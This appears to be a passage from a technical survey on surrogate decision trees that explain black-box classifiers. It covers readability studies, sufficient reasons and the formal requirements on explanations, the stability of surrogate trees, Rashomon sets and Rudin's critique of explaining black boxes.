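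**Tests on grouped concepts.** The Concept Tree of Renard and colleagues is a version of TREPAN for data with many related features. An expert or a clustering algorithm first sorts the features into groups, such as "labour market" or "housing". Each node can combine several conditions, as in TREPAN's m-of-n tests, but only from one group. Five conditions about the labour market should be easier to grasp than five unrelated ones. Grouping also avoids having to choose one feature arbitrarily from a set of near-duplicates.

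Requiring all the conditions in a test to come from one group could lower fidelity, since the best combination may span two groups. The experiment on unemployment data is too noisy to show whether it does. With one condition per test, the restriction has no effect, because every feature belongs to some group. The two versions of Concept Tree should then choose the same tests as TREPAN, apart from random sampling, yet the three fidelities were 65%, 71% and 74%. The differences with three or five conditions per test were no larger. Renard and colleagues relied on economists to judge readability and did not test readers' performance.

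In *Confident Interpretations of Black Box Classifiers*, Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek (2021) fit a separate tree for each class, and each tree overestimates its class. For loans, one tree would refuse everyone the black box κ refuses and some others, while a second would approve everyone κ approves and some others. κ should therefore approve anyone the first tree approves and refuse anyone the second tree refuses.

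The diagonal example shows the drawback of using two trees. With five columns, one staircase can run entirely above the diagonal and another below it. The corresponding trees have nine leaves each and make no mistakes outside the strip between the staircases. But inside the strip, which covers 20% of the square, the trees disagree, so the reader can't tell from them what κ decides. A single tree with ten leaves always gives an answer but is wrong on 5% of the square.

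When only a large tree is faithful enough, *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends publishing it with readable summaries, such as a short set of rules, or plots of how the output changes with one feature.

### Training the black box to suit a small tree

An organisation that trains its own black box can also make κ easier to describe. In 2018, Mike Wu and colleagues proposed tree regularisation, which trains a neural network to minimise

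```
(prediction error of κ) + λ × (average path length of a tree fitted to κ)
```

The path length changes in jumps as the network's weights change, so gradient-based training can't minimise it directly. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to estimate the path length from the weights and used that estimate as the penalty.

L1-orthogonal regularisation, which Nina Schaaf and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds two penalties to the network's training and needs no tree during that training. The L1 penalty pushes many weights to zero, so each unit depends on few inputs. The orthogonality penalty pushes the weight vectors of units in the same layer towards right angles with one another. Together, the penalties tend to align these vectors with single features, which favours decision boundaries that a tree can follow with fewer splits.

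Both methods change the black box itself. Making the network simpler may also make it less accurate, so λ now trades readability against the quality of the model's decisions instead of the fidelity of the tree. An auditor who can only query κ cannot use either method. If a bank retrains its model this way, the new surrogate describes the new model and may be wrong about decisions the old model made.

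### Which trees people can use

The size penalty rests on the assumption that smaller trees are easier to use, which several experiments have tested. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues asked business students with no experience of decision tables, trees or rules to use them for three tasks: classifying a case, checking whether a statement was consistent with a model, and deciding whether two models were equivalent. They recorded the students' accuracy, time and confidence. The students did better with decision tables, in which each case matches exactly one row, than with trees or rules.

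Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, studied trees in more detail. They recruited 69 students, data-mining experts and other IT specialists, of whom 52 completed the whole survey of 98 questions. The trees classified the same 101 zoo animals that Amgoud and colleagues used, and those that respondents rated had between 3 and 10 leaves. Four tasks tested whether people could use a tree:

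| Task | What respondents had to do | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class of an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Explain | Say which features must change to reach another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Discover | Find an unusual property of some animals in a class | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

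Nearly everyone found classification easy. On the "discover" task, which requires looking over much of the tree, experts answered 89% of the questions correctly and students 64%. People who use a surrogate to look for unexpected behaviour in κ may make similar mistakes, because that work is closer to discovery than to classification.

People took longer to answer questions about larger trees and found them harder, but tree size had little effect on the share of correct answers. The depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer a question had the strongest influence on time and perceived difficulty. If that leaf was near the root, the size of the rest of the tree had little effect on either.

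More recent experiments mostly compare trees with other formats. The 231 online participants in *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) predicted a trained agent's decisions more accurately with a tree than with a text description. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) tested explanations of an image classifier. Participants scored 74.7% on a prediction task with trees and 62.8% with linear models, in about the same time. Neither comparison shows how large a tree can get before people start making mistakes.

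Some people dislike even very small trees. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for non-experts, several participants did not want the first screen to show a tree with two features and two layers. One thought it looked like a computer program. Another wanted the tree to mark only their own position, so they could follow the branch for their house.

Preferences also differ by profession. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested four ways of writing short rules and scores for loan and fraud decisions. With each form, participants answered between 92% and 100% of questions about a feature's effect correctly. Finance and risk specialists most often chose a rule that gives only the direction of each effect, doing so in 57% of assessments. AI researchers chose that form in 18% of assessments and preferred forms with points in 72%.

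### Whether node count measures readability

For small trees, the number of leaves is a good measure of how hard a tree is to understand. Piltaver and colleagues asked respondents to rate the difficulty of 11 trees, and the average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.88 with the total number of nodes and 0.57 with depth. When respondents compared a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10, over 90% found the smaller tree easier. These results provide little evidence about trees with 50 or 100 leaves, which are needed to approximate many black boxes. Di Castro and Bertini asked five experienced users to describe a model using their tool and the FICO data, and two of the users spent almost an hour on it.

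How a tree is presented can matter as much as its size. In Piltaver and colleagues' study, respondents preferred the smaller tree by an average of 1.92 points on a scale from −3 to 3. They preferred a drawn tree to the same tree in plain text by 2.31 points, and meaningful feature names to meaningless ones by 1.54. An analyst may therefore gain more by improving the labels and the drawing than by deleting tests and losing fidelity.

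Node count also doesn't reflect how hard each node is to read. A TREPAN node can hold several conditions, and a model-based tree with two leaves may contain dozens of coefficients, so a comparison between kinds of tree should count conditions and coefficients as well as nodes.

People do not always find shorter explanations more convincing. For *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people, who saw pairs of rules and chose the more plausible one. The rules in a pair covered similar numbers of cases but usually differed in length. People showed no general preference for short rules, and in two of the four domains they slightly preferred longer ones. But plausibility differs from comprehensibility, which Fürnkranz and colleagues define by how few mistakes people make when they apply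 a model to new cases. People could find a longer rule more plausible even if it is no easier to use and no more faithful to κ.

For someone who wants to understand one decision, the length of the path matters more than the size of the tree. In a balanced tree with seven tests, every applicant answers three questions. In a chain of seven tests, each of which settles half of the remaining applicants, the average is just under two questions, but a few people answer seven. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites five to nine conditions as a suggested limit for human understanding. Its trees with a depth limit of 20 produced explanations well above that range and were less accurate than trees limited to a depth of 4. Those trees predicted true classes, so the loss of accuracy may not carry over to surrogates, but the long paths would be just as hard to read.

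The penalty in the objective can be chosen to suit how the tree will be used. If an auditor has to check the whole tree, the penalty can be based on the number of leaves or conditions. If a bank sends each applicant a single path, the penalty can instead be based on the average path length, with the path to each leaf weighted by the share of applicants who reach it.

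## Reading explanations of single decisions off the tree

A bank that refuses a loan may have to explain that one decision to the applicant. A surrogate tree provides an explanation immediately, because the tests on the applicant's path form an if–then rule that leads to the tree's decision. But a path often includes conditions that are unnecessary for the decision. The rule also describes the surrogate σ, which may differ from the black box κ on inputs outside the dataset D.

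### Tests that the decision did not need

The loan tree from the first section refuses applicants who have missed a payment unless they have both an income above $30,000 and a guarantor. For an applicant with a missed payment, a good income and no guarantor, the path gives this rule:

```
missed a payment  AND  income above $30,000  AND  no guarantor   →   REFUSE
```

The rule is correct for this tree, but it lists a good income among the grounds for refusal. If the applicant earned less, the tree would still predict a refusal, one test earlier. The missed payment and the lack of a guarantor are therefore enough for a refusal at any income.

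Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call such tests redundant and report finding them in most of the example trees they took from textbooks and surveys. One of these trees predicts whether someone will read a message. For a short follow-up message from a known author, the path tests the length, whether the message starts a new thread, and the author, although the length and the author are enough to determine the prediction.

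Even trees optimised to be as small and accurate as possible contain redundant tests. In published examples of such trees, Izza and colleagues found redundancy on 55% to 75% of the paths. One path in a tree for tic-tac-toe tests five squares, although the values of two corner squares guarantee the class. In trees for larger datasets, some paths had more than seven times as many redundant features as necessary ones.

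A better learning algorithm cannot always remove the redundancy. Suppose κ refuses any applicant who shows at least one of 20 warning signs. Every tree that matches κ exactly has to test the signs one after another and can stop early only if it finds one. If an applicant's only warning sign is the last one tested, the path has 20 tests, and the resulting rule includes the absence of the other 19 signs as conditions for refusal, even though the last sign alone is enough. Izza and colleagues prove that this happens whatever order the tree uses.

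### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason contains only feature values that together guarantee the class. The guarantee always refers to a particular set of inputs, X:

```
E is a sufficient reason for κ's decision on x, over X, if
    x has every feature value in E, and
    κ(y) = κ(x) for every input y in X that has every value in E
```

A sufficient reason is also called a weak abductive explanation. It is minimal if, after dropping any one of its values, the rest no longer guarantee the prediction. Some authors use the term "sufficient reason" only for minimal ones.

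X can be the dataset D or the entire feature space. A reason that holds over the feature space also holds over D, but the reverse is not always true. In the exclusive-or example, where D contains only two of the four possible inputs, "f2 = 0" is a sufficient reason over D for the class of the first row. It fails over the feature space because the input (1, 0) also has f2 = 0 but belongs to the other class.

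One decision can have several minimal reasons. If an applicant has no missed payments, a good income and a guarantor, the loan tree's approval follows from the lack of missed payments alone, and also from the income and guarantor together. Only the first reason comes from the applicant's path through the tree. Izza and colleagues focus on reasons from the path because these apply to everyone who reaches the same leaf.

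To check a candidate reason over D, one looks for a row that matches it but has another class. Comparing up to n feature values in each of the m rows takes O(mn) time, or at most 500,000 comparisons for 10,000 rows and 50 features. To find a minimal reason, one can start with all the input's feature values and try dropping each in turn, which takes O(mn²) time.

Amgoud and colleagues report that checking a candidate explanation for the classifier κ over the whole feature space is co-NP-complete. One counterexample disproves a candidate, but no known polynomial-time method always finds one if it exists, even when κ's inner workings are known and κ classifies any single input quickly. If κ can only be queried, a candidate that fixes three of 50 yes/no features leaves 2^47 inputs to check, which would take about four and a half years at a million queries per second.

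A third choice for X is the set of inputs that can occur. Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*, show that dependencies between features can then produce a very large number of reasons. Suppose κ admits every candidate who has passed an exam, and passing means answering at least 10 of 19 questions correctly. For a candidate who answered all 19 correctly, any ten of the answers form a minimal sufficient reason, which gives 92,378 reasons. "Passed the exam" is another, and it covers every case the others cover. Cooper and Amgoud therefore prefer the reasons that apply to the largest number of possible inputs, although finding them takes more computation.

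### Requirements that cannot all hold

Because reasons over the feature space are so hard to check, many explanation methods work from a dataset. Amgoud and colleagues studied what such methods can guarantee. They proposed ten requirements, of which five matter most here:

| Requirement | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only feature values that the explained input has. |
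| Validity | No row of D matches the explanation but has another class. |
| Success | Every row of D has at least one explanation. |
| Coherence | Explanations for different classes never apply to the same possible input. |
| Irreducibility | If one drops any value from an explanation, some row of D with another class matches what is left. |

A method meets Feasibility and Validity exactly when all its explanations are sufficient reasons over D. Coherence is stricter than Validity because it also applies to inputs outside D.

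No method can guarantee Feasibility, Success, Coherence and Irreducibility together for every dataset. Amgoud and colleagues prove this with three rows, shown here as loan applicants:

| Applicant | Missed a payment | Guarantor | κ's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | approve |
| 2 | yes | no | refuse |
| 3 | no | no | refer to a clerk |

The only possible explanation for applicant 1's approval is "has a guarantor". "No missed payment" is not sufficient over D, because applicant 3 has no missed payment either and got a different decision. "Has a guarantor" is sufficient, and so are the two facts together, but Irreducibility rules out the pair because the guarantor alone is enough. By the same argument, the only possible explanation for applicant 2's refusal is "missed a payment".

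A person with both a missed payment and a guarantor is a possible input, although nobody in D has both. One explanation implies that κ approves this person and the other implies that κ refuses them, which violates Coherence.

The proof doesn't need to assume Validity, because Validity follows from Feasibility, Success and Coherence. If an explanation for one row also matched a row of another class, the second row would have its own explanation too, and both would apply to it.

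The conflict does not arise in every dataset. If κ had approved applicant 3, "no missed payment" and "missed a payment" would explain all three decisions without contradiction. The theorem rules out only a method that meets all four requirements on every dataset.

An earlier paper, *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations* (Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier, 2023), had already found a conflict between Success and Coherence for methods that return minimal reasons. Its methods give up one or the other. Amgoud and colleagues now recommend giving up Irreducibility instead. They argue that laws on the right to an explanation make Success necessary, and that Coherence protects people from erroneous explanations. As a result, some explanations contain more than the data require.

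The simplest method of this kind returns the entire input as the explanation. It meets Feasibility, Validity, Success and Coherence, but the applicant learns nothing from it.

### The surrogate explainer

A more useful method, which Amgoud and colleagues call the surrogate explainer, has two steps:

1. Build a tree σ that agrees with κ on every row of D.
2. Explain κ's decision on a row by giving sufficient reasons for σ's decision on it, over the whole feature space.

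The method meets Feasibility by definition. It meets Success because all of a row's values together always form a sufficient reason, even if no shorter one exists. It meets Validity because a reason that holds for σ on all inputs also holds on the rows of D, where σ and κ agree.

The explanations are coherent because they all come from one tree, σ. If reasons for two different classes applied to the same input, they would guarantee that σ gives it both classes, but a tree gives each input only one.

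The second step would be intractable for an arbitrary classifier, but it is easy for a tree. The path to each leaf completely describes the region of the feature space that the leaf covers, so one can check the leaves instead of the individual inputs. Izza and colleagues count a candidate as a sufficient reason if it conflicts with the path to every leaf that predicts another class. A candidate and a path conflict if they require different values for the same feature.

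The test is exact. If the candidate is compatible with the path to a leaf of another class, one can combine their conditions and fill in the remaining features freely to get an input that has all the candidate's values but reaches that leaf. If the candidate conflicts with every path to a leaf of another class, no such input exists.

For the refused applicant with a good income, the candidate is "missed a payment and no guarantor". The loan tree has two leaves for approval:

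| Path to an approval | Conflict with the candidate |
|---|---|
| No missed payment | The candidate requires a missed payment. |
| Missed payment, income above $30,000, guarantor | The candidate requires that there is no guarantor. |

The candidate reason, "missed a payment" and "no guarantor", conflicts with both paths, so it is sufficient. It is also minimal, because "missed a payment" alone conflicts only with the first path and "no guarantor" alone conflicts only with the second.

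A program can check a candidate explanation without listing all the paths. It starts at the root. At each node, it follows only the matching branch if the candidate contains the tested feature, and every branch otherwise. The candidate passes if all the leaves it reaches have the same class as the explained input. Each check visits a node at most once, and a consistent tree for m rows with yes/no features needs at most 2m − 1 nodes, including leaves.

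To find a minimal reason, the program starts with the conditions on the path and tries dropping each in turn. This takes time at most proportional to the size of the tree times the number of features. For a tree trained on 10,000 rows with 50 features, that is about a million node visits.

Amgoud and colleagues prove (Theorem 18) that a surrogate explainer based on a decision tree can be found in polynomial time. Their proof uses the fact that ID3 builds a consistent tree in polynomial time, and the leaf test lets explanations be computed from that tree in polynomial time too. The reason left after dropping conditions depends on the order in which they are dropped, and it need not be the shortest. Izza and colleagues note that finding the shortest reason is NP-hard even for a tree.

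### The requirements it fails

According to Theorem 19, the surrogate explainer meets Feasibility, Validity, Success and Coherence and fails the other six requirements. It fails Irreducibility because it returns every sufficient reason for σ, including the complete row. Returning only the minimal reasons would not solve this, because a reason can be minimal for σ over the feature space and still contain more than is needed for D alone.

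It also fails Monotonicity, which requires an explanation to remain valid when the analyst adds rows to D. Suppose κ approves exactly those applicants who have a guarantor. D contains two applicants without homes. κ approves the one with a guarantor and refuses the other. A tree that approves anyone with a guarantor or a home is consistent with these rows. Under this tree, having a guarantor is a sufficient reason for the approval, as it is under κ.

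The analyst then adds a home owner without a guarantor, whom κ refuses. The old tree would approve this person, so the analyst needs a new tree. One consistent tree approves only people who have a guarantor and do not own a home. For this tree, "has a guarantor" is no longer sufficient, because the tree would refuse a home owner with a guarantor. Adding a correct row has led the method to drop an explanation that was true of κ.

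Both trees are more complicated than necessary, and ID3 would test only the guarantor in each case. But the surrogate explainer accepts any consistent σ, so it cannot guarantee that it will preserve true explanations.

### An antelope and a crow

Amgoud and colleagues compare the methods on the zoo dataset, again assuming that κ puts every animal in its correct class.

The minimal reason over D for classifying the antelope as a mammal is {milk = 1}, because every animal in the dataset that gives milk is a mammal. For the crow it is {feathers = 1}, because every animal in the dataset with feathers is a bird. No animal in D has both features, but the feature space contains inputs that do. Such an input would be a mammal under the first reason and a bird under the second, so the two reasons are incoherent.

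Their "irrefutable" method avoids the problem by discarding every reason over D that could apply to the same input as a reason for another class. It discards {milk = 1}, for example, because it is compatible with {feathers = 1}. The antelope's explanation then becomes much longer: the animal gives milk, breathes, is the size of a cat or larger, and has hair, teeth, a backbone, a tail and four legs. It has no feathers or venom and does not fly, live in water, hunt or lay eggs.

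This explanation uses 14 of the 16 features, and dropping any one of them would make it refutable. Since the other two are yes/no features, the explanation covers only four possible inputs. Checking whether a reason is irrefutable takes O(n²m²) time. This is manageable for 101 animals, but for 10,000 rows and 50 features the formula gives 2.5 × 10^11 steps.

The surrogate explainer gives much shorter reasons. ID3's tree, which starts with milk, sends every animal that gives it to a leaf for mammals.

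| Method | Antelope is a mammal | Crow is a bird | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal reasons over D | milk = 1 | feathers = 1 | no |
| Irrefutable reasons | 14 features | not reported | yes |
| Surrogate explainer with ID3 | milk = 1 | milk = 0, feathers = 1 | yes |

The crow's explanation shows that satisfying Coherence can mean violating Irreducibility. Feathers alone are enough over D, so "milk = 0" is redundant, but it keeps the explanation from applying to a feathered animal that gives milk.

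The short reasons depend on the tree's predictions for inputs outside D. The reason {milk = 1} covers half the feature space, including animals with gills, feathers or eight legs, and the tree classifies everything in that half as a mammal. The dataset contains no evidence about how κ would classify most of these inputs. The irrefutable explanation is nearly useless partly because it covers so little beyond the data.

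### Rules for a different outcome

A refused applicant may care less about why the bank refused than about what would have led to an approval, which is what a contrastive explanation gives. On a tree, the paths to the other class provide such explanations. The applicant with a missed payment, a good income and no guarantor could reach an approval in two ways:

```
no missed payment                                                →   APPROVE
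missed a payment  AND  income above $30,000  AND  has a guarantor   →   APPROVE
```

The first requires changing the payment record and the second finding a guarantor. The payment record and the guarantor are also the two features in the minimal sufficient reason for the refusal. More generally, every contrastive explanation must change at least one feature in each sufficient reason, because any reason left intact would still guarantee the old class. Izza and colleagues use this relationship to compute one kind of explanation from the other.

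The applicant cannot undo a missed payment, so only the second rule is useful as advice. REASONX, a tool from State and colleagues, lets the user enter facts like this as linear constraints, which are equations or inequalities between weighted sums of features. It translates each path of the tree into such constraints and combines them with the user's. It can then return the rules for another class that are still possible, or search for the closest input that satisfies one of them.

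The user does not need to specify every feature. In an example from State and colleagues, a tree classifies a cup of water as liquid if the room temperature plus the warming from a heater is between 0 and 100 °C. If the user enters only a room temperature of −10 °C, REASONX can calculate that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. A loan applicant could ask which incomes would lead to approval without first deciding on a guarantor.

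These answers also describe the tree, so κ might still refuse the applicant who finds a guarantor. One query to κ can check this for a particular changed application, whereas confirming a sufficient reason can require trillions. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper extend the study of formal requirements to contrastive explanations and note that most existing methods offer only one type of contrastive explanation.

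### Another tree, other reasons

The surrogate explainer's reasons depend on which consistent tree the analyst happens to build. For the zoo animals, one could test feathers first, classify every animal with feathers as a bird, and test milk only on the others. With further tests for the remaining classes, this tree can also agree with κ on all 101 animals. But the reasons change:

| Tree | Antelope is a mammal | Crow is a bird | An animal with feathers that gives milk |
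|---|---|---|---|
| Milk first | milk = 1 | milk = 0, feathers = 1 | mammal |
| Feathers first | feathers = 0, milk = 1 | feathers = 1 | bird |

Each tree gives a coherent set of explanations, and D provides no basis for choosing between them. Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge that the selection of σ is "essentially an arbitrary choice", so the reasons derived from σ need not be κ's reasons over the feature space.

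They also prove that, for any coherent set of sufficient reasons over D that includes at least one for every row, there is a surrogate that agrees with κ on D and for which all these reasons hold over the whole feature space. The surrogate can be a decision tree or a list of at most m if–then rules. Meeting the four requirements therefore does not show that an explanation is true of κ outside D.

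Asking κ to classify an animal with feathers that gives milk would rule out at least one of the two trees. But the feature space contains more than 65,000 other inputs outside the dataset, and trees consistent with κ's known answers can still disagree on any of them.

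## Whether a faithful surrogate explains the black box

A surrogate tree can match every recorded decision of a black box and still give the wrong reason for each one. The simplest case is a dataset in which two features always coincide, because the tree may split on one while the black box uses the other.

### Two features that always coincide

Suppose a bank's black box κ refuses applicants who have missed a payment and approves everyone else. D contains 1,000 applicants, 300 of whom have missed a payment. By coincidence, those 300 are the only applicants in D who live in the northern district of the city.

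| Missed a payment | Northern district | Applicants in D | Black box κ | Surrogate σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 300 | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | 700 | approve | approve |
| yes | no | 0 | refuse | approve |
| no | yes | 0 | approve | refuse |

Both features have the same information gain, so the learner's choice may depend only on the order of the columns. If it picks the district, the tree has one test and a fidelity of 100% on D. Its fidelity would be the same on new applicants from the same population. Yet anyone who read the tree would conclude that the bank refuses people because of where they live.

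The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. It found that race contributed to the formula even alongside age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) objects that the formula did not show this. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and a linear formula cannot capture a curved effect of age. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so its contribution may reflect effects of those variables that the formula missed. Rudin does not claim to know that COMPAS ignores race, since its owner keeps the calculation secret.

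The opposite error is also possible, because a surrogate with high fidelity can omit a feature that the black box relies on.

### Outputs, dependence and computation

The district tree shows that the district predicts κ's decision perfectly among these 1,000 applicants, but it does not show whether κ depends on the district. A classifier depends on a feature if, for at least one input, changing that feature alone changes the class. The bank can test for this by submitting an applicant from the northern district, then resubmitting the same applicant with only the district changed.

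If two queries that differ only in the applicant's district get different answers, κ depends on district. Identical answers are much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because κ might use district only for kinds of applicants that nobody has tried. If σ agrees with κ on the entire feature space, the two are the same function, so σ correctly predicts what κ would output after any change to an applicant's details.

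Even then, the tree may not show how κ reaches its answers. Suppose κ applies the earlier 2-of-3 rule on income, home ownership and a guarantor by counting the conditions an applicant meets. The equivalent tree with five tests must start with one of the conditions, and any of the three works equally well as the root, but κ treats them alike and tests none of them first.

An applicant who wants to know what would change a refusal needs to know what κ depends on, but not the steps it goes through internally. An engineer who has to repair κ needs to know those steps. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, and either term would be accurate for the district tree.

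### How much the tree varies from one sample to the next

Features that coincide exactly are an extreme case. More often, two features score almost equally well, and which one the learner selects depends on the random choice of inputs. A different test near the root then changes every node below it.

In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) measured how often this happens when the black box stays fixed. For each of eight datasets, they trained one random forest of 200 trees and fitted 100 surrogates to it, each with up to five levels of tests. In the baseline version, every surrogate used a new random sample nine times as large as the forest's training set. In their own version, the learner could query the forest up to 500,000 times for each split. They counted two surrogates as different if any feature or threshold differed.

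| Dataset | Different trees, fixed sample size | Different trees, up to 500,000 queries per split | Appearances of the most common tree in the second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate model | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Fetal heart traces | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
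| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |

With a fixed sample size, almost every repetition produced a new tree. This overstates how much the trees differed in meaning, because a slightly different threshold was enough for a tree to count as new. The extra queries hardly affected fidelity. Surrogates built with and without them agreed with the forest on roughly 80% of inputs or more, so a reader could not have told from a fidelity score that the structure of a fixed-sample tree was largely due to chance.

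Whether it matters that chance helped select the tree's tests depends on what the tree is for. The depression dataset comes from an 88-question screening tool, and the most common surrogate reduces it to at most five questions while agreeing with the forest 90% of the time. If a clinic uses that tree in place of the forest, the tree's tests determine the result, regardless of how they were selected. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker require reproducibility only when the tree is supposed to reveal something about the forest.

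Their learner compares the best split at each node with its rivals and estimates how likely a fresh sample would be to favour one of them. If the risk is too high, it makes more queries. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, apply the same idea to whole trees. To keep the chance that a new sample reverses the ranking of two trees below a chosen level, the number of queries n must satisfy

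```
n  >  2 × z² × σ_d² / d²
```

Here d is the difference between the two trees' average errors in imitating κ, σ_d is the standard deviation of that difference from one input to the next, and z is 1.645 for a 5% risk. Suppose κ has two classes and the trees disagree with each other on 10% of inputs, so σ_d² is about 0.1. If their fidelities differ by one percentage point, we need about 5,400 queries. We need about 541,000 if they differ by a tenth of a point, and 54 million if they differ by a hundredth.

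Zhou, Xu and Hooker tested the method on trees of depth 3, again fitting 100 surrogates to one forest. This time they counted two trees as different only if they used different features. On mammography data, the most common structure appeared in 44% of repetitions with 1,000 queries and in all repetitions with up to 100,000. Without the extra queries, at least 64 trees split first on whether the mass had an irregular shape, and at least 27 on whether its margin was sharply defined. On breast cancer data, the share of the most common structure rose from 11% to 94%. For trees of depth 7 on the same data, the method did not visibly help, because too many candidates were almost equally good.

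Lu and Lee give a theoretical reason to expect stability. They prove that the chosen split converges to the best one as the number of queries n grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For a feature with a range of width w, their approximate 95% interval for the best threshold extends 3w/(2n) to either side of the estimate. For incomes from $0 to $100,000, a thousand queries would locate the threshold to within about $150. They checked the interval on a black box with a single feature and a single jump, which is the easiest case. In a simulation with two features and nine splits, eight of the splits used the same feature in every repetition and the ninth did so in 97% of them.

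### What more queries cannot settle

More queries remove sampling noise but do not resolve a tie between two splits. In the formula above, the required number of queries grows without limit as d approaches zero, and Lu and Lee's theorem assumes that one split is strictly the best. They consider exact ties rare in practice and harmless, because the tied splits are equivalent and either is a reasonable choice. Although the two splits are equivalent as predictors, the district and the missed payment are not equivalent reasons for refusing a loan.

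The breast cancer data contain a near-tie between the radius and the perimeter of the same cell nuclei, which both appear at the top of competing trees. For a circle, each of these determines the other. With extra queries, 94 of the 100 trees began with the radius and the other six with the perimeter. A tiny difference in score is enough to produce this consistency, but a doctor who saw only this result might infer that the forest relies more on radius than on perimeter.

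Generating inputs in which the tied features vary separately can break a tie, but such inputs may be unrealistic. Zhou, Xu and Hooker found that sampling each feature independently made depth-3 trees more stable.

A reproducible test on a feature is also weaker evidence than a direct query. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker fitted a tree to a forest that predicted reoffending among 7,214 defendants from Florida. Of the tree's 15 tests, 13 concern age or the number of prior offences, one concerns sex, and one concerns whether the defendant is African American. The race test applies to 918 defendants. An auditor could check whether the forest's predictions for them depend on race by changing that entry in each record and querying the forest again, which takes 918 queries if the original predictions are on file.

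All these experiments kept the black box fixed. Lu and Lee also compared surrogates of different black boxes trained on the same 506 records of Boston house prices. The three most important features in the tree for a random forest were the share of low-status residents, the number of rooms and air pollution. In the tree for a support vector machine, crime replaced air pollution. Lu and Lee consider both explanations valid and suggest that an estate agent choose the one that suits the client's interests. This may be reasonable advice for someone studying the housing market, but a bank that values homes with the random forest cannot explain its valuations with a tree fitted to the support vector machine.

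### Many trees that are almost equally faithful

Refitting a tree a hundred times samples only a few of the possible descriptions. A newer line of research tries to list every tree that is nearly as good as the best one. The resulting collection is called a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) defines it with a tolerance ε, and Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, use an equivalent definition:

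```
score(t)      =  (rows on which tree t is wrong) + γ × (leaves of t)
Rashomon set  =  all trees t within the depth limit with  score(t) ≤ (1 + ε) × lowest score
```

These researchers fit their trees to true classes, but the definition also works with κ's predictions. Suppose there are 10,000 labelled rows, a penalty γ of 200 per leaf and a tolerance of 3%. If the best tree has five leaves and disagrees with κ on 800 rows, its score is 800 + 5 × 200 = 1,800, and the limit is 3% higher, at 1,854. Every other five-leaf tree with up to 854 disagreements belongs to the set, so fidelities from 92.0% down to about 91.5% count as practically equal.

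With only 20 yes/no features, there are about 8.4 × 10^18 candidate trees of depth 4. Heile and colleagues' algorithm, PRAXIS, avoids most of them by quickly estimating whether a partly built tree can still finish within the limit. On a dataset of customer cancellations with 472 yes/no features, it took 35 seconds, while the exact SORTeD method took more than 34 hours. Where the complete set was available for comparison, PRAXIS recovered over 98% of the trees on average. On each of two datasets, it found more than a million trees that scored better than the best tree from a competing approximate method.

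Most of these methods first reduce numerical features to a few yes/no thresholds, so they miss trees that differ only in the exact cutoff. *ArborEnum* (2026) removes this restriction and can list the complete set for many datasets with continuous features.

A list of all the equally good surrogate trees within the limits shows how much choice the analyst had. If every tree on the list tests missed payments, any equally good tree within the limits must include that test. If half of them test the district instead, a report that presents only one tree hides the fact that the analyst could have chosen a tree with a different test. More queries would not necessarily shorten the list. Two ten-node trees may each match the black box κ on 92% of inputs but fail on different inputs, and further queries would only measure the two percentages more precisely.

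### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin concludes from problems like these that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions, such as bail and medical treatment, and use interpretable models instead. She argues that an imperfect surrogate is wrong somewhere, that a perfect one would make the black box unnecessary, and that interpretable models are often just as accurate.

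Rudin argues that if a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong, and a reader who cannot tell which ones cannot trust any of them.

For an individual decision, though, a bank has both models' answers, so it can withhold the tree's explanation from every applicant whom σ and κ classify differently. This check removes explanations of decisions κ did not make, but it leaves explanations that give the wrong reason for κ's actual decision. The district tree agrees with κ about all 1,000 applicants, so the check would remove none of its misleading explanations. Fidelity is therefore a poor estimate of the share of correct explanations, which may be much lower.

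Someone who wants only a summary can avoid the problem by stating how often the surrogate matches the black box. "This rule matched the black box for 94% of 1,000 fresh applicants" is a true statement about κ's outputs, however κ works inside.

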